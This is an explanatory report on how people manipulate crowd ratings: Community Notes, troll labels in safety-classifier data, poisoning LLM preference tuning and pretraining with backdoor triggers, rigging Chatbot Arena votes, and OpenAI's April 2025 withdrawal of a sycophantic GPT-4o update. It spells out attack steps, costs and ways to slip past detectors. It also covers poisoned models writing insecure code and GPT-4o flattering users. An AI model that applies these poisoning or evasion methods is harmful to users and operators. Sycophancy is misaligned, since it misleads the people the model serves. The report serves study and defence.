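The attacker could divide the accounts into two groups and have each group imitate real partisans for a few months. Each account would have to approve what its supposed side approves and also match the final outcome in about two thirds of its valid ratings. This takes more work than verifying a phone number. It also makes the accounts useful to other users for a time, because they have to help good notes succeed.

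But an attacker can check whether the algorithm has put their accounts on the intended sides. X publishes the algorithm and, after 48 hours, all the ratings, which let Nudo and colleagues audit the system. An attacker could run the same code and find their own accounts in the data by looking for the ratings they had made. With hijacked accounts, they could skip this work, since those accounts may already have genuine records on both sides.

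Once the accounts are ready, an attack on an obscure post might not need many of them. If nobody else rated the note, five approvals from each side would give it a note term of 0.82 in the simplified example. Popular posts are harder to attack because their notes get more ratings. The displayed notes in Chuai and colleagues' data received 183 ratings on average, so ten false ratings would be about 5% of the total.

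The Telegram subscribers would not have to disguise their views to block a true note, because one side's rejection can be enough. The bridging rule is therefore better at keeping one-sided notes from readers than at stopping one side from blocking a good note.

### Correct notes on divided questions

Critics object that people can disagree about a note for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. If one party's supporters reject a correct note about a politician they like, the algorithm will treat the note much like a partisan attack. ISD found that accurate, well-sourced notes on politically charged events often went unpublished. Truong and colleagues also cite the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, which examined misleading posts for which contributors had written accurate notes and found that X never showed the notes to users on 74% of those posts.

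Defenders reply that a note has to persuade people as well as be correct. Wojcik and colleagues aimed to find informative notes that a broad range of users considered helpful. If X displayed notes that only one side accepted, the other side might stop trusting all of them. X also leaves the original post up whether or not it displays a note, so displaying a wrong note would add a new false statement.

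Many notes also fail because too few people rate them. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes with the status "needs more ratings" had fewer than ten ratings, too few in practice for display. Fortune (2025) reports that the most prolific English-language contributor was a bot-like account that flagged cryptocurrency scams. It submitted more than 43,000 notes, of which 3.1% were displayed. Scam warnings are hardly partisan, so political disagreement is unlikely to explain most of those failures.

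This reply doesn't help with posts that attract plenty of raters who disagree. Chuai and colleagues found that displayed notes on political and health posts were more likely than others to disappear, even though false claims on these subjects can do serious harm. They suggest that professional fact-checkers could take the lead on such posts. Agreement between people who usually disagree is reasonable evidence that a note will be widely accepted, but its absence is weak evidence that the note is wrong.

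### AI systems that write notes

Since September 2025, X has allowed AI systems to propose notes, while people still do all the rating. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) counted 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts by the end of March 2026, or 7.4% of all notes written in those seven months. The AI notes reached "helpful" status 18% of the time, more than double the rate for notes written by people.

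The number of AI notes has since grown considerably. In June 2026, a single system, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that became "helpful". Its notes received only 22% of the ratings. Miller and colleagues, the X staff who run Community Notes and built the system, also report that 42% of the posts with a helpful note had no note proposed by a person.

An AI writer has to earn the right to submit many notes. Its daily limit depends on its *hit rate*:

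hit rate = (helpful notes − not helpful notes) / all notes counted

An AI writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with a hit rate of 20% can submit the maximum of 500. Human writers' notes become "helpful" 10.4% of the time and "not helpful" 9.0% of the time, counting only notes with enough ratings or a decided status. An AI writer with that record would have a hit rate of 1.4% (10.4% minus 9.0%) and could submit five notes a day. If eight of its last ten decided notes were "not helpful", its limit would fall to two. A good record lets an AI writer submit more notes for rating, but doesn't give it a vote on whether they appear.

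The Community Writer also learns from the ratings, as one of its two writing models has had extra training on what people previously found helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method for such training called *reinforcement learning from community feedback*. A reward model would predict how different types of raters would respond to a draft and use those predictions to estimate the draft's note term. Training would then make drafts with a high estimated note term more likely. A draft that one side liked and the other disliked would earn little reward, whereas counting approvals could favour it if the first side had more raters.

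Li and colleagues warn that a model trained in this way could learn to write persuasive but wrong notes, or bland ones that offend nobody. They suggest also rewarding new styles and approaches, and giving raters AI tools for checking claims. Miller and colleagues compare the Community Writer with other writers mainly by people's ratings of the notes, so their results don't show whether it is more accurate.

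Hostile ratings could affect an AI writer in ways they wouldn't affect a person. Before submitting a draft, the Community Writer compares it with 100 of its recent notes that succeeded and 100 that failed, and drops the draft if it repeats a pattern found in the failures. A campaign that sank several correct notes on one subject might therefore cause it to drop later drafts on that subject. It also checks for new ratings every minute and can delete a note after only three ratings if a model predicts with high confidence that the note will fail. The model takes raters' viewpoints into account, which should help it discount one-sided opposition, but a coordinated attack is hard to recognise from three ratings.

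## A public chatbot and its trolls: judging the user or the message

Community Notes collects many people's ratings of the same note. A chatbot's operator usually can't, because conversations are private and only one person sees most answers. To judge that person's rating, the operator can examine the message itself or look at how the same person has rated other messages. Ju and colleagues at Meta compared these two approaches in 2022. Their comparison is still useful, but the error rates are a poor guide to today's models because the classifier had 128 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

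### Twenty users, half of them trolls

Their test, SafetyMix, trains a classifier to tell safe chat messages from unsafe ones, such as abuse. It draws on 30,000 messages written by paid workers, half of them ordinary and half deliberately hard to classify, such as insults without swear words. Each training set has 200 messages, about ten from each simulated user. Half the users are honest "helpers" who label their messages correctly. The others are trolls of one of these kinds:

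- Standard trolls give the wrong label to 80% of their messages, which are ordinary ones.
- Master trolls do the same with messages that are hard to classify.
- Lazy trolls label 80% of their messages at random, so about 40% of their labels are wrong.
- Safe trolls mark everything as safe, and unsafe trolls mark everything as unsafe.
- Gaslight trolls submit only subtle unsafe messages and mark them all as safe.

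Each filter starts by dividing the training messages into several parts. For each part, it trains a model on the others and uses that model to predict the part's labels. Per-example removal deletes every message whose label differs from the prediction. Per-user removal deletes all of a user's messages if too many of their labels differ. A combined filter removes the worst users entirely, then removes individual messages from everyone else.

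Suppose the limit is 50%. If three of a user's ten labels differ from the predictions, per-user removal keeps all ten messages and the combined filter deletes three. If eight differ, both methods delete all ten.

The table gives the classifier's error rate on correctly labelled messages after training, with errors on safe and unsafe messages counting equally.

| Users in the training data | No filter | Per example | Per user | Combined | Perfect removal |
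|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers only | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Half standard trolls | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Half master trolls | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Half lazy trolls | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Half safe trolls | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Half unsafe trolls | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Half gaslight trolls | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

Judging users alone worked less well against standard trolls than judging messages alone. Standard trolls label a fifth of their messages correctly, and removing a troll discards those messages too. Judging users alone also keeps the false labels of any troll who stays under the limit. The combined filter can use a more lenient limit for users because its second step removes many of the remaining false labels.

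The combined filter still deleted a lot of good data. It caught 83% of the standard trolls' false labels, but only 54% of the messages it removed had false labels. In a training set with 80 false labels and 120 correct ones, it would delete about 66 of the false labels and 57 of the correct ones. The classifier improved anyway, because the false labels had hurt it more than losing the correct ones did.

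### Scoring a message together with its author

Ju and colleagues also tested a softer rule, which gives each message a score based partly on its author's other messages:

score = α · f + (1 − α) · g

Here f is the probability the model assigns to the user's label, g is the average of f over the user's other messages, and α sets how much the message itself matters. If α is 1, the score depends only on the message. The filter deletes messages that score below a threshold.

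Suppose α and the threshold are both 0.5, and the model gives a probability of 0.6 to a label. If the user's other labels average 0.3, the message scores 0.45 and the filter deletes it. If they average 0.9, the message scores 0.75 and stays. The user with the 0.9 average can occasionally disagree strongly with the model, since even a label with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.55. But an attacker who labels nine messages honestly gets the same protection when they label the tenth falsely.

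This rule cut the error rate to 15% against standard trolls and 9% against lazy ones. The combined filter worked better against most kinds of troll, but this rule was the only user-level method that did not raise the error rate when everyone was honest, which matters to an operator who expects few trolls.

### Subtle abuse that everyone marks as safe

Every user-level method made the classifier worse against gaslight trolls. The error rate was 21% without a filter, 28% with the combined filter, 30% with the soft score and 38% with per-user removal. In this test, per-user removal deleted 63% of the trolls' messages and none of the helpers', so wrongly deleting helpers' messages cannot explain its higher error rate.

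Ju and colleagues suggest that part of the problem was that the training data had no correctly labelled messages of this kind. A model trained without any subtle insults marked as unsafe has little basis for predicting that label. The trolls also submitted only unsafe messages and marked them all as safe, which left the training data unbalanced.

Real chatbots can face the same problem. A company that trains a chatbot to imitate its users' messages in effect treats every message as acceptable unless something marks it otherwise. MITRE's account of Tay describes this kind of failure.

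### BlenderBot 3 and its real users

In August 2022 Meta opened a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States. Its technical report, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), says Meta would train the model in successive large batches and not update it during conversations. This gave Meta time to filter what users had sent.

Ju and colleagues had three paid workers judge each of 527 messages that the public sent in 81 conversations. The soft score, which considers a user's other messages, identified the poor messages more accurately than a filter that judged each message alone. But the test was small and did not include false ratings. The scores came from a safety classifier already trained on other data, so the test also avoided the difficulty of having a classifier learn from the same users it judges.

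In the follow-up, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations with BlenderBot 3 and tested a filter on real ratings. They trained a reward model to recognise good messages, using ratings from users, from paid workers or from both.

| Ratings used | Accuracy of the reward model |
|---|---|
| 94,428 thumbs up or down from users | 80.7% |
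| The same, after per-user removal | 82.0% |
| 22,928 ratings from paid workers | 88.8% |
| Both, with per-user removal for the users' ratings | 89.2% |

Per-user removal therefore helped far less than a smaller number of ratings from paid workers whom Meta had trained and checked. The test somewhat favours these workers, because it counts an answer as correct when three of them agree on it. If users valued something that the workers did not, the test would count the users as wrong.

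The filter may have achieved little because few of the ratings were hostile. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, which was true of 26% of conversations. In these conversations, paid workers approved of 81% of the answers that users had liked, compared with 92% in other conversations. Much of the feedback from people who were rude to the chatbot therefore seems to have been genuine. Many disagreements were also ordinary differences of judgment. For example, the workers considered 53% of the answers that users had called nonsensical to be good.

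Users' messages were less useful for training than their ratings. When a smaller version of the chatbot was trained to imitate those messages, the share of its answers that the reward model rated as good fell from 83% to 79%.

### How a filter can discard people who are right

SafetyMix's filters treat people as unreliable if they disagree with a model trained on everyone's labels. If most people make the same mistake, the model learns it too, and people who avoid it look unreliable.

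Suppose 18 of 20 users do not recognise a coded insult and mark messages containing it as safe. The other two recognise it and mark them as unsafe. The model learns from the 18 and predicts "safe", so per-example removal deletes the two users' correct labels. If those two see the insult often enough, per-user removal also deletes everything else they contributed. The next model then has no correctly labelled examples of the insult, as if all the trolls had been gaslight trolls. Ju and colleagues did not study whether such errors grow when a system repeatedly filters and retrains.

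In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) found this kind of harm in two sets of data from real raters: judgments about harmful language from 123 people, and a survey of 207 online workers. Earlier checks had identified 15% of the first group and 19% of the second as spammers. Three common filters, which score people mainly by how well their answers match everyone else's, often removed people with minority opinions instead of spammers.

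In the harmful-language data, the filters did best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of people, although far more people than that were spammers. In the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than a rule that removed nobody. As the filters removed more people, the average answers moved away from those of the genuine raters.

The filters failed partly because they were built on the assumption that spammers answer at random. Most real spammers looked like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. Someone who always picks the most common answer can agree with the majority more often than a careful person who sometimes dissents. Fleisig and colleagues recommend also using test questions with known answers, and evidence such as the time spent on each task. They found only two suitable datasets among 22, because researchers rarely keep spammers'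 answers.

Another approach allows for real disagreement between groups. *NUTMEG* (2025) estimates separate answers for a majority and a minority. In simulations it recovered both, even though the minority supplied a quarter as much data. Its accuracy for the minority fell by about four percentage points on average as spam rose from zero to 25%, and some items had too few minority ratings to distinguish dissent from spam.

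### Learning how far to trust each rater

Newer methods for preference tuning estimate each person's reliability while the language model trains. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, calculate how likely each stated preference is to be correct:

confidence = p · η / (p · η + (1 − p) · (1 − η))

Here p is the probability that the current model assigns to the person's choice, and η is the person's estimated reliability. If p is 0.2, the choice gets a confidence of 0.69 when the person's reliability is 0.9, and 0.27 when it is 0.6. In the second case, training puts a weight of 0.27 on the stated preference and 0.73 on its opposite. A person's reliability then becomes the average confidence of their choices, and the process repeats.

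Cao and colleagues tested the method on preferences from 227 people. One model trained with it beat a reference model in 44% of comparisons, up from 39% with ordinary preference tuning. The researchers acknowledge that if the starting model is badly wrong, the method may assign high confidence to wrong preferences. Their proof that it recovers people's true reliability assumes a model whose probabilities are already correct.

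*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) also estimates people's reliability from their judgments of the same answers and gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable people agree. The model therefore learns least from controversial questions, whichever side is right.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, show each user two answers, one from a model known to be stronger, rather than comparing users with one another. Someone who clicks at random will choose the stronger model's answer 50% of the time, or about 25 times in 50 comparisons. If people who read carefully prefer that answer 74% of the time, they will choose it about 37 times.

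In a simulation with 400 users, keeping only the 80% who seemed most attentive typically raised the trained model's win rate by about five percentage points. The filter had no effect when both answers came from the same model. It is meant to detect carelessness, so a hostile user could pass by choosing honestly on most questions. The filter could also mistake an attentive user with unusual tastes for a careless one.

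### Trust that can become negative

Someone who is consistently wrong provides useful information if the system knows to reverse their answers. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each expert a trust value that can be negative. Their model predicts that an expert will prefer option A to option B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−trust · (R_A − R_B)))

where R_A and R_B are the learned values of the two options. If A is better by 2 points, an expert with a trust of 1 should choose it 88% of the time. The figure is 50% for a trust of 0 and 12% for a trust of −1. The system learns the trust values and the values of the options together, and a negative trust makes it learn the reverse of what that expert says.

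These equations have two solutions that fit equally well. Reversing the value of every option and the trust in every expert leaves the system's predictions unchanged but makes it pursue the opposite goal. Hosseini and colleagues try to reach the right solution by starting with all options valued equally and all experts trusted equally, so that the larger group of experts determines the direction of the first step.

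Simulations with ten experts covered every possible mix of reliable, random and hostile. The system chose the right direction in about 99% of runs when reliable experts outnumbered hostile ones. In a separate test with one reliable expert and three hostile ones, it was wrong every time.

They then used the method to train simulated robots. With three reliable experts and one hostile one, a robot learned to sweep an object into a target about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true goal. A method that weighted all experts equally almost never succeeded. In a walking task with little feedback, replacing a random expert with a hostile one raised the score from 263 to 533, because the system could reverse the hostile expert's answers.

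The simulated experts were hostile in a simple way. When an expert reversed only some of its answers, the system reduced its trust in that expert towards zero but did not invert it. In the tests with ten experts, each also supplied 256 comparisons, while a SafetyMix user supplied about ten labels and many chatbot users supply fewer.

Inversion also creates new risks. An attacker who has deliberately earned a trust of −1 can mislead the system by giving truthful feedback. A minority that consistently wants something different from the majority could also receive negative trust. The system would then treat the minority's ratings as evidence for the opposite of what its members want, which is worse than ignoring them.

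### When most raters are wrong about one subject

A single trust value also fails for people who are honest about some subjects and not others. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, study a system that repeatedly chooses an action, receives scores from several raters and tries to learn which actions are best. They prove that no method can do this from the scores alone if most raters may be wrong in some contexts.

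The argument compares two cases that differ only in who is right. Suppose ten raters all score arithmetic answers honestly, but on a medical question seven favour answer A and three favour answer B. A is right in one case and B in the other. The system receives the same scores in both, so it must behave the same way in both, and it will do badly in at least one. The raters' records on arithmetic don't help, because all ten are equally good. Taking the median or weighting people by agreement doesn't help either, since both methods use only the scores.

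In the worse of the two cases, the expected total loss is at least

¼ · Δ · μ · T

where Δ is the cost of a wrong choice, μ is the share of decisions that fall in the disputed contexts and T is the number of decisions. If a wrong choice costs 0.4, one decision in ten is disputed and the system makes 10,000 decisions, it loses at least 100. More feedback of the same kind does not reduce the rate of loss. Their earlier paper, *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026), showed that when raters favour the wrong action, a system that learns to win approval efficiently will keep choosing it.

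The system needs some information from outside the group. The influence limiter got this from the target's later rating. Ghasemi and Crowley audit a random sample of decisions to find out whether the chosen action was good. Their method compares each rater's scores with the audits and learns in which contexts to trust that rater. It then weights all the scores accordingly, including those for unaudited decisions.

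The test used ten simulated raters. Two were honest, three told the truth in half of the contexts and reversed it in the other half, and five gave every action a score near 1. Plain averaging kept making mistakes, and taking the median was even worse. With audits, the method learned to rely on the two honest raters and to use the three partly honest ones mainly where they told the truth. Auditing about 5% of decisions was enough in this simulation, but less than 1% was too little.

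Auditing 5% of decisions could mean an enormous number of audits for a large service, which might not need that many. The part of the theoretical loss that comes from misplaced trust grows in proportion to √(T / p), where T is the number of decisions and p is the share audited. This loss per decision depends on the total number of audits, p · T, so a service that makes millions of decisions could audit a much smaller share.

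The guarantee holds only if attackers cannot corrupt the audits, the audits identify reliable raters better than chance, and each rater's honesty follows a fairly simple pattern. Ghasemi and Crowley treat wrongly trusting a liar as much worse than wrongly distrusting an honest rater, because the first creates a lasting error and the second only slows learning. That is reasonable when the honest raters all know the same truth and can replace one another, but less so for the two users who recognised the coded insult, since nobody else could supply what they knew. When people want different things from a chatbot, there is also no single right answer for an audit to reveal.

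Random audits also rarely reach uncommon subjects. If a disputed subject accounts for 1% of decisions and the operator audits 5% of all decisions at random, only about one decision in 2,000 is both on that subject and audited. An operator who knows where raters are likely to be wrong can learn more from the same number of audits by concentrating them there.

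## How few ratings can change a language model for everyone

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that someone who can only write prompts and rate answers can change what a language model tells other people after the next round of preference tuning. In their main experiments, a few hundred ratings had a measurable effect. An attacker can choose a subject that random audits are unlikely to reach.

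### Why ratings alone are enough

An ordinary user cannot write the model's answers or edit its training data. But language models answer partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and a malicious user can look for prompts that make a particular false answer fairly likely. The user then approves the false answer when it appears and disapproves of the true one. When the company trains on these ratings, the model becomes more likely to give the false answer.

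The attack works best when the model is undecided. Suppose a prompt can lead to only two answers, and the model gives the false one with probability p. In a simplified version of the training, each approval pushes the model towards the false answer by an amount proportional to 1 − p, because an answer that is already almost certain can hardly become more likely. The attacker can approve the false answer in a share p of attempts, so the average push per attempt is proportional to

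p · (1 − p)

This is 0.25 if p is 0.5, but only about 0.01 if p is 0.01 or 0.99. Hillel and colleagues checked that prompts can bring p close to 0.5. GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43% of attempts, and two small models gave it in 47% and 68%.

A model that becomes more likely to make a false statement in reply to the attacker's odd prompt also becomes more likely to make it when other people ask plain questions about the same subject.

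### What a few hundred ratings changed

Most of the experiments used Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Hillel and colleagues tuned it with KTO, a method that needs only a yes or no for each answer. A public collection of preference data stood in for ordinary users' feedback. The standard training set had 2,000 examples, of which 200 were poisoned.

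One attack was meant to make the model treat an invented animal as real. In a test with two options, the model chose the false statement 5% of the time before the attack and 51% after it, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the plain question. An attacker who could edit the training data directly would have raised the rate to 97%.

Another attack planted false financial news, such as a sudden fall in the stock market. Before the attack, the model already chose the false headline 34% of the time. The first version of the paper reports that 250 to 1,000 poisoned ratings raised this to between 75% and 87%. The model's scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed in either attack, so developers who relied on such tests to approve a release would have approved the poisoned model.

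However, people rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two statements. A 2026 version of the paper, presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR, added open questions, and the attack did much worse on them. With up to 5,000 training examples, of which 10% to 40% were poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. It took 5,000 poisoned examples in a set of 10,000 to get false answers 16% of the time. For large amounts of data, the researchers' poster reports rates of 11% for the invented animal and 8% for the news.

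After training on the standard set with 200 poisoned examples, however, the model wrote insecure code in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. The code didn't check a website's security certificate, which allows a third party to intercept the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already knows how to do is easier than making it believe something new. If so, a few ratings are more dangerous to a model's habits than to its knowledge of facts.

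In the 2026 version, Hillel and colleagues also tested DPO, a tuning method that learns from pairs of answers. They reported figures of 11% in the two-option test and 5% for open questions. They call these effects comparable to KTO's, but 11% is far below the 51% or 65% for KTO. The attack is therefore possible with DPO, though apparently much weaker.

### The number of poisoned ratings and their share

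Hillel and colleagues found that honest ratings protect a model against false ones less than a company might expect. In the first version of the paper, 1,000 poisoned ratings produced a success rate of 85% when mixed with 2,000 ordinary ones, and 73% when mixed with 10,000. The poisoned share fell from 33% to 9%, but the attack kept about three quarters of its effect, as its gain over the starting rate of 34% fell from 51 percentage points to 39.

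The 2026 version describes the 73% result as a ratio of 1 to 100, which would mean 100 poisoned ratings were enough. That conflicts with the first version, and 1,000 is the more cautious reading.

Hillel and colleagues argue that poisoned ratings work because they all push the model in one direction, while most ordinary ratings concern other subjects and don't counteract them. This suggests that honest ratings of answers to the same question should weaken the attack, as in Hardt and colleagues' formula for collective action, but Hillel and colleagues did not test this. A lie about a small company that nobody else asks about may therefore face no opposing ratings, whereas a lie about a famous company would face ratings from everyone who approves of correct answers.

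Even 10,000 ordinary ratings are few compared with what a popular chatbot collects. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence about large datasets in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They studied *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Their attacker plants a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. In this case, the behaviour is producing gibberish.

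Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attacker had needed to poison the same share of the text at every size, attacking the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents.

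The researchers found the same pattern in *fine-tuning*, a later stage of training with far fewer examples. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch to German after a trigger. Whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned ones to succeed more than 80% of the time.

These experiments gave the attacker the most favourable conditions. The attacker wrote whole training examples instead of rating the model's answers, and nobody else used the trigger, so no clean example contradicted the poisoned ones. The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the behaviour the attacker wants. A backdoor needed 250 documents, while 5,000 poisoned ratings rarely made Zephyr repeat a false claim when answering an open question. The experiments do show that adding unrelated clean data is a poor defence.

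### Speed offers little help

Souly and colleagues also varied when the model saw the poisoned examples. In fine-tuning, the attack worked best when the examples were spread evenly through the training data. In a pretraining experiment, the attacker needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same training steps. An attacker therefore doesn't need to send ratings in a burst, and a limit on how quickly ratings are sent would not make slow poisoning less effective.

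Weakening each update makes poisoning somewhat harder. When Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, to a sixteenth of its highest value, the number of poisoned examples needed for GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 20 to 90. But a lower learning rate would also make the model learn more slowly from honest users.

Training on clean data afterwards can remove a backdoor. In a version of Meta's Llama model, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples reduced the attack's success to almost zero. Continuing to pretrain another model on clean data weakened its backdoor only slowly. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the later stages that turn a model into a chatbot. A company that keeps tuning on fresh feedback may eventually remove an old backdoor, provided the attacker doesn't keep submitting poisoned feedback.

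### How many accounts 250 ratings require

If the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share, a large user base gives little protection, but a cap on each account might help. As with spam reports, a cap forces the attacker to find more accounts. The table shows how many accounts the attacker would need and what it would cost to verify them by phone at $0.26 each, the average American price in the Cambridge index.

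| Ratings counted per account | Accounts for 250 ratings | Verification cost | Accounts for 1,000 ratings | Verification cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | $65 | 1,000 | $260 |
| 5 | 50 | $13 | 200 | $52 |
| 50 | 5 | $1.30 | 20 | $5.20 |

Neither version of *LLM Hypnosis* tested caps or any other defence, so these figures come only from arithmetic. They suggest that a cap would stop a lone user with one account but would hardly hinder anyone willing to spend $65. If the cap is five ratings a day instead of five per training round, one account can supply 250 ratings in 50 days.

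A cap would protect better if new accounts also started with very little weight, as in the influence limiter, but a chatbot's operator often lacks the later evidence that this rule needs. The operator could instead limit the combined weight of all ratings about one claim. A limit of 50 would cancel 200 of the attacker's 250 ratings, even if each came from a different account. But it would also cancel 200 ratings from 250 honest users who had noticed the same mistake, so the operator would need to check the claim before discarding any ratings.

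### Buying a place on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by public vote, gives another measure of how much influence a few accounts can have. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer before the site reveals the models' names. The votes do not train the models, but a high rank is valuable publicity for the company that made the model.

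The secrecy is meant to prevent people from voting for a favourite. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that it is easy to get around. For most of the models they examined, a simple program could identify the model from the words in its answer with more than 95% accuracy. An attacker can use such a program to find the favoured model and vote for it.

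The researchers, who included members of the Chatbot Arena team, simulated this attack on 1.67 million past votes. It took 3,127 votes to raise the fifth-ranked model to first place, but only 381 to raise the 129th-ranked model four places. The fifth-ranked model already had 47,703 votes and the other had 2,443, so honest votes made manipulation harder here, as expected when every vote about a model affects the same score. This supports the idea that honest feedback mainly protects the subject it is about.

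Few comparisons include the model an attacker wants to promote. To cast those 3,127 votes, the attacker had to submit about 206,000 prompts. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack as

cost = ⌈N / m⌉ · account price + N · price per action + cost of the recognition program

Here N is the number of actions, m is the number that each account may take, and ⌈N / m⌉ is the number of accounts needed, rounded up. Without defences, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so the attacker pays about $440, nearly all of it for the program. With a cap of 50 prompts per account, the attacker would need 4,120 accounts, which would add about $1,070 at the American verification price. The cap would affect few honest visitors. The 1.67 million votes came from 477,322 people, an average of 3.5 each, so at most 7% of these people can have cast 50 or more.

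Refusing to count repeated prompts seems to make the attack much more expensive. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that preparing the program for each new prompt costs about $2.20. The attack on first place would then cost about $6,900 if only the prompts behind actual votes had to be new, or $453,000 if every prompt did.

This estimate may be too high. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained one program to recognise 25 models, and it did so well enough to raise a model's rank even with prompts it had not seen in training. An attacker with such a program would not have to pay for each new prompt.

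Min and colleagues also found a way for an attacker to waste fewer prompts. Chatbot Arena calculates all its scores together, so a vote between two models slightly changes the position of others. An attacker can therefore vote in every comparison, choosing whichever result helps the favoured model most. In an idealised simulation, 20,000 such votes raised a model by about ten places, compared with four places for an attacker who voted only when that model appeared. Adding 100,000 votes from other users reduced the attack's gain by only about one place on average.

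They tested three defences:

- Suspending accounts that repeat the same choice many times removed 80% of the gain from one simple strategy, in which the attacker abstains unless the favoured model appears. An attacker can avoid this by varying the other votes.
- A statistical test for unusual voters caught some strategies. One of them escaped most of the time after the attacker made about 20% of the votes look normal, which cost less than 15% of the gain in rank.
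- Discarding votes that contradicted a strong expectation left the two best strategies with gains of six and seven places, instead of ten and nine.

The last of these also distorts honest voting. In its strictest form, it ignores any vote against a model that had more than a 70% chance of winning, based on past results. If honest voters prefer one model to another in 75% of comparisons, the filter deletes the other 25% of votes, and the first model appears to win every time.

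Huang, Nasr and colleagues proposed a different defense against attackers who copy normal voting. These attackers use the public ranking to learn what normal votes look like. If the site publishes slightly altered scores, anyone who copies them will vote differently from real voters in a way the operator can detect. Larger alterations made attackers easier to catch but also made the published ranking less accurate.

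All of this was simulated. At the time of the study, the Chatbot Arena team knew of no attempt to manipulate the real ranking. Huang, Nasr and colleagues report that the site already had rate limits, bot protection and a way to detect malicious users, and was adding logins and tests to tell people from bots.

### What to record about each rating

An operator can look for such attacks only if it keeps the right records. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, propose logging each piece of feedback with its source's authority level, how often that source submits feedback, and a score for how unusual the feedback is. Authority matters because a trained employee's rating deserves more trust than an anonymous visitor's.

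They also recommend comparing each group of users with its own past behavior. A 400% rise in five-star ratings for one tool, all from a single region or range of internet addresses, would deserve investigation. So would ratings that arrive in bursts or at fixed intervals, because scripts often produce these patterns. If less safe answers start to receive more praise than safer ones, someone may be training the system to stop refusing.

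Zhang and colleagues proposed these ideas in a position paper and did not test them, so their work does not show how many attacks the signals would catch or how many honest users they would flag.

A careful version of the attack on Zephyr would probably evade some of the signals. If 50 accounts each sent five ratings at irregular times over a month, the total would be only about eight a day, and no account would be doing anything unusual. Grouping ratings by subject would reveal more. If people normally rate ten answers a month about a small company, another 250 would stand out even on a service that receives millions of ratings.

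The operator can also use the subject of the feedback to decide what to test before release. Engineers could ask both the old and the new model the questions that received feedback, then check any facts that changed against a trusted source. For code, they could scan the new model's answers for known security flaws. These tests would catch errors that a general knowledge test misses, but they would miss a backdoor unless the test questions happened to include its trigger.

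## When sincere ratings mislead: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

The attacks on Zephyr and Chatbot Arena relied on people who rated or voted dishonestly. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It had trained the update partly on ratings that were probably sincere. The updated model was *sycophantic*: it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. When one user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model replied that it had potential. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this exchange in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

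### From release to rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several reward signals score the model's answers during training, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

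Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version while the rest kept the old one. Those who got the update liked it, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries they were also more likely to come back daily. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead.

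OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI's "early assessment" is that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believes that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings "likely" amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

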